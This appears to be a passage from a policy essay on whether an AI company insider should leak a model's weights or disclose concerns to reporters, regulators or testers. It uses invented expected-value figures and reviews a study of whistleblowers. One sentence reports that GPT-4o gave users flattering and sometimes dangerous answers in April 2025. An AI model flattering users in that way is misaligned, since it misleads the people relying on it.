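If an insider releases a model's weights so that anyone can run it, the company would find it much harder to deny what the model can do than if the insider had only described it. But an expert who has examined the model or its test records can usually settle that dispute too. If the company admits what the model can do but denies having hidden it, the weights don't show whether the denial is true.

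A stronger argument is that institutions may learn the truth and do nothing. Some evidence from California supports this. According to Transformer, a single adviser reviews the confidential risk summaries that developers send the state. Even the governor cannot legally compel a company to respond. Mackenzie Arnold, a lawyer quoted in the article, said that OpenAI's attack on Hugging Face would apparently not count as a reportable incident under the safety laws of California, New York or Illinois.

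Weak regulation makes secrecy worse, but it also leaves the public less protected after a leak. The institutions that failed to supervise one company would then face thousands of unknown users, some of them criminals or hostile governments. Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026) reports that researchers at the security company Dream found in August 2026 that someone had used open-source AI agents in an automated attack on Taiwan's government.

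The most principled argument for handing over the technology is that exclusive control of it is itself the wrong, and describing that control would not end it. An employee who believes this may see no point in waiting for permission.

By leaking the model, she would be deciding for everyone, including the people whom misuse would hurt. She can fairly object that executives also decide for everyone when they keep the model to themselves. But they can still release it if a court, a new law or public pressure changes their minds, while no later decision can withdraw a leaked model. When OpenAI's GPT-4o began giving users flattering and sometimes dangerous answers in April 2025, the company went back to an earlier version. It could not have done that for gpt-oss-120b, an open-weight OpenAI model that people were downloading more than 3 million times a month, as Casper and colleagues point out.

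The risk of a mistaken leak also grows with the number of people who could leak. Suppose that 100 employees can copy the weights, and that each has an independent 1% chance of wrongly concluding that a leak would be safe and acting on it. The chance that at least one does so is 1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 63%. Philosophers call this problem the *unilateralist's curse*. The most optimistic person in the group decides the outcome, even if the other 99 judged correctly. An employee should therefore doubt her own estimate if she finds that careful colleagues with the same information disagree with her.

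### A worked example

Some invented numbers can show how these considerations affect each other. Suppose that wide access to a withheld model would be worth 3 units a month to the public. The employee thinks there is a probability of 0.8 that misuse would cost 1 unit a month and a probability of 0.2 that it would cost 10. She does not know which it will be. If she leaks the weights, the expected result for each month is

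3 − (0.8 × 1 + 0.2 × 10) = 3 − 2.8 = 0.2

Suppose she tells a reporter about the model instead. If institutions act, they have it checked, and the company releases it only if the harm turns out to be low. The public then gains 3 − 1 = 2 with probability 0.8 and nothing otherwise, for an expected gain of 0.8 × 2 = 1.6. If institutions do nothing, the model stays secret and the public gains nothing. The expected value of telling the reporter is therefore 1.6 times the probability that institutions act.

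| What the employee does | Severe harm of 10 | Severe harm of 20 |
|---|---|---|
| Leaks the weights | 0.2 | −1.8 |
| Tells a reporter; institutions act with probability 0.3 | 0.48 | 0.48 |
| Tells a reporter; institutions act with probability 0.1 | 0.16 | 0.16 |
| Does nothing | 0 | 0 |

When the severe harm is 10, she does better by talking to the reporter if institutions have at least a one-in-eight chance of acting. She can distrust them a good deal and still prefer a conduct disclosure, because a check separates the safe case from the dangerous one. In the dangerous case, release would do the public 7 units more harm than good, and a leak would bring that loss along with the benefit.

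If the severe harm is 20, leaking is worse than doing nothing. The value of telling the reporter does not change, because the check would stop a release in the severe case. She then has no reason to leak, however little she trusts the institutions.

The positive result for leaking also depends on estimates more precise than anyone can make about the misuse of a new model. It disappears if the severe harm is 11 instead of 10, or if its probability is slightly above 22% instead of 20%.

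A defender of leaking might object that the employee could talk to the reporter first and leak only if the institutions fail. If the institutions have a 0.3 probability of succeeding, that plan has a value of 0.48 + 0.7 × 0.2 = 0.62, more than either act alone. The arithmetic is correct, but the plan still starts with the reporter, and its extra value depends entirely on the 0.2 assigned to leaking, which is a fragile estimate.

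Someone who shares Hall's fear of a monopoly might value an end to exclusive control at 1 extra unit a month, making access worth 4. Leaking then yields 1.2. A check followed by a safe release would also end the monopoly, so it yields 0.8 × 3 = 2.4. Disclosing the conduct would therefore match leaking if institutions had a 50% chance of acting. If the severe harm is 20, leaking still loses 0.8.

The model leaves out delay, and delay favours the leaker. Suppose that open models would catch up in three months, after which the leak would make no difference. Leaking is then worth 3 × 0.2 = 0.6. With access at its original value of 3 and a probability of 0.3 that institutions act, telling the reporter is worth less than leaking if the check takes longer than 1.75 months. If open models took six months to catch up, the check could take up to 3.5 months before leaking was worth more. But these figures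 assume that the harm stops when open models catch up. Someone who used the leaked AI to start an epidemic in the first month would cause harm for much longer.

The calculation also adds up gains and losses as if the same people received both, but a software company might get most of the benefit while a hospital suffered the attack. The table gives no value to what the public learns about the AI model when institutions do nothing, although voters may use that knowledge later. It also leaves out the encouragement that a news story gives rivals and the chance that the check is wrong. If the check missed one severe case in four, the value of a successful disclosure would fall from 1.6 to 1.25, still far above the 0.2 from leaking.

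### Steps short of a leak

The employee has options between making a phone call and uploading the protected technology. She can give a regulator evidence, including technical material that would be dangerous to publish in a newspaper, though her legal protection depends on what she reports and to whom. If the regulator's office is small, she will help it most by telling it exactly what to request, for example by giving the number and date of a failed test.

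If she fears that the company will alter a report, she can publish the report's *hash*, a short code that a computer calculates from the file. Changing even one letter of the report would change the code, and nobody can reconstruct a long report from its code. If a court or committee later obtains the report, it can check whether this is the version she saw. Publishing the hash would reveal no technical content and would make a false denial much riskier for the company.

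The employee can also press the company to allow supervised outside testing. Testers can use the model and study its weights on machines the company controls, without taking a copy. This largely meets the need to check the company's claims. But the company might choose friendly testers or forbid them to publish bad results, so she should ask that someone independent choose the testers and that they be free to publish.

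Axios reports that in August 2026 Z.ai let only selected security partners use GLM-5.3, in controlled settings. By October Barry ranked it the best open-weight model for hacking, so the restriction seems to have been temporary. That month's Firefox experiment shows why the decision to end restricted access matters as much as the decision to begin it. Casper and colleagues recommend staged access because developers can watch for unexpected uses and change their plans before they publish the weights. An employee who wants the model to become public could ask for staged access, with outsiders involved in the final decision.

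Giving the weights privately to a government laboratory would be safer than posting them publicly, but would still be a capability disclosure. The laboratory might lose the file or use the model for its own purposes. If its staff only want to test the model, they can ask the company for access, and the employee can tell them what to ask for.

### What other whistleblowers did

In *Insights for an AI Whistleblower Office From 30 Case Studies*, Beri and Baker (2026) examined how insiders moved through steps like these. They took a random sample from published lists of notable whistleblowers, with cases from 1978 to 2020 in 15 industries. They used interviews and news reports to record each whistleblower's motives, whom they told and what happened to them.

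At least 87% of the whistleblowers appeared to have some moral motive, but many had other motives too. At least a third bore a grudge, and 27% had a financial incentive. Mixed motives are therefore normal among people who expose real wrongdoing, and a company can't refute an employee's allegations by showing that she was angry with her manager.

Half of the whistleblowers made their first report inside the organisation, but at least 83% made their last one to someone outside. Between 57% and 67% suffered retaliation. Beri and Baker could judge in only 17 cases whether doubt that anyone would act had been a deterrent, and in 12 of those it had. Insiders seem to go to outsiders partly because earlier reports achieve nothing, so a company that wants to keep disputes internal needs to respond to internal reports. Beri and Baker recommend a well-staffed government office that would accept anonymous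 reports, reward useful ones and advise employees who are unsure whether what they have seen is a violation.

As Beri and Baker acknowledge, the sample includes only people whose reports succeeded, and mostly famous ones. It cannot show how often reporting works or how many insiders gave up. With 30 cases, each person changes a percentage by more than three points.

The study is even less informative about people who might leak model weights. It covers reports of wrongdoing, and its cases end in 2020, three years before the LLaMA leak, so it cannot show whether weight leakers usually have moral motives or whether an employee whose warnings fail becomes more likely to upload a model. At least 90% of the whistleblowers knew the general nature and scale of the wrongdoing they reported, but someone who leaks weights has to predict what strangers will do with them. Her good motives are not evidence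 that she can predict this.
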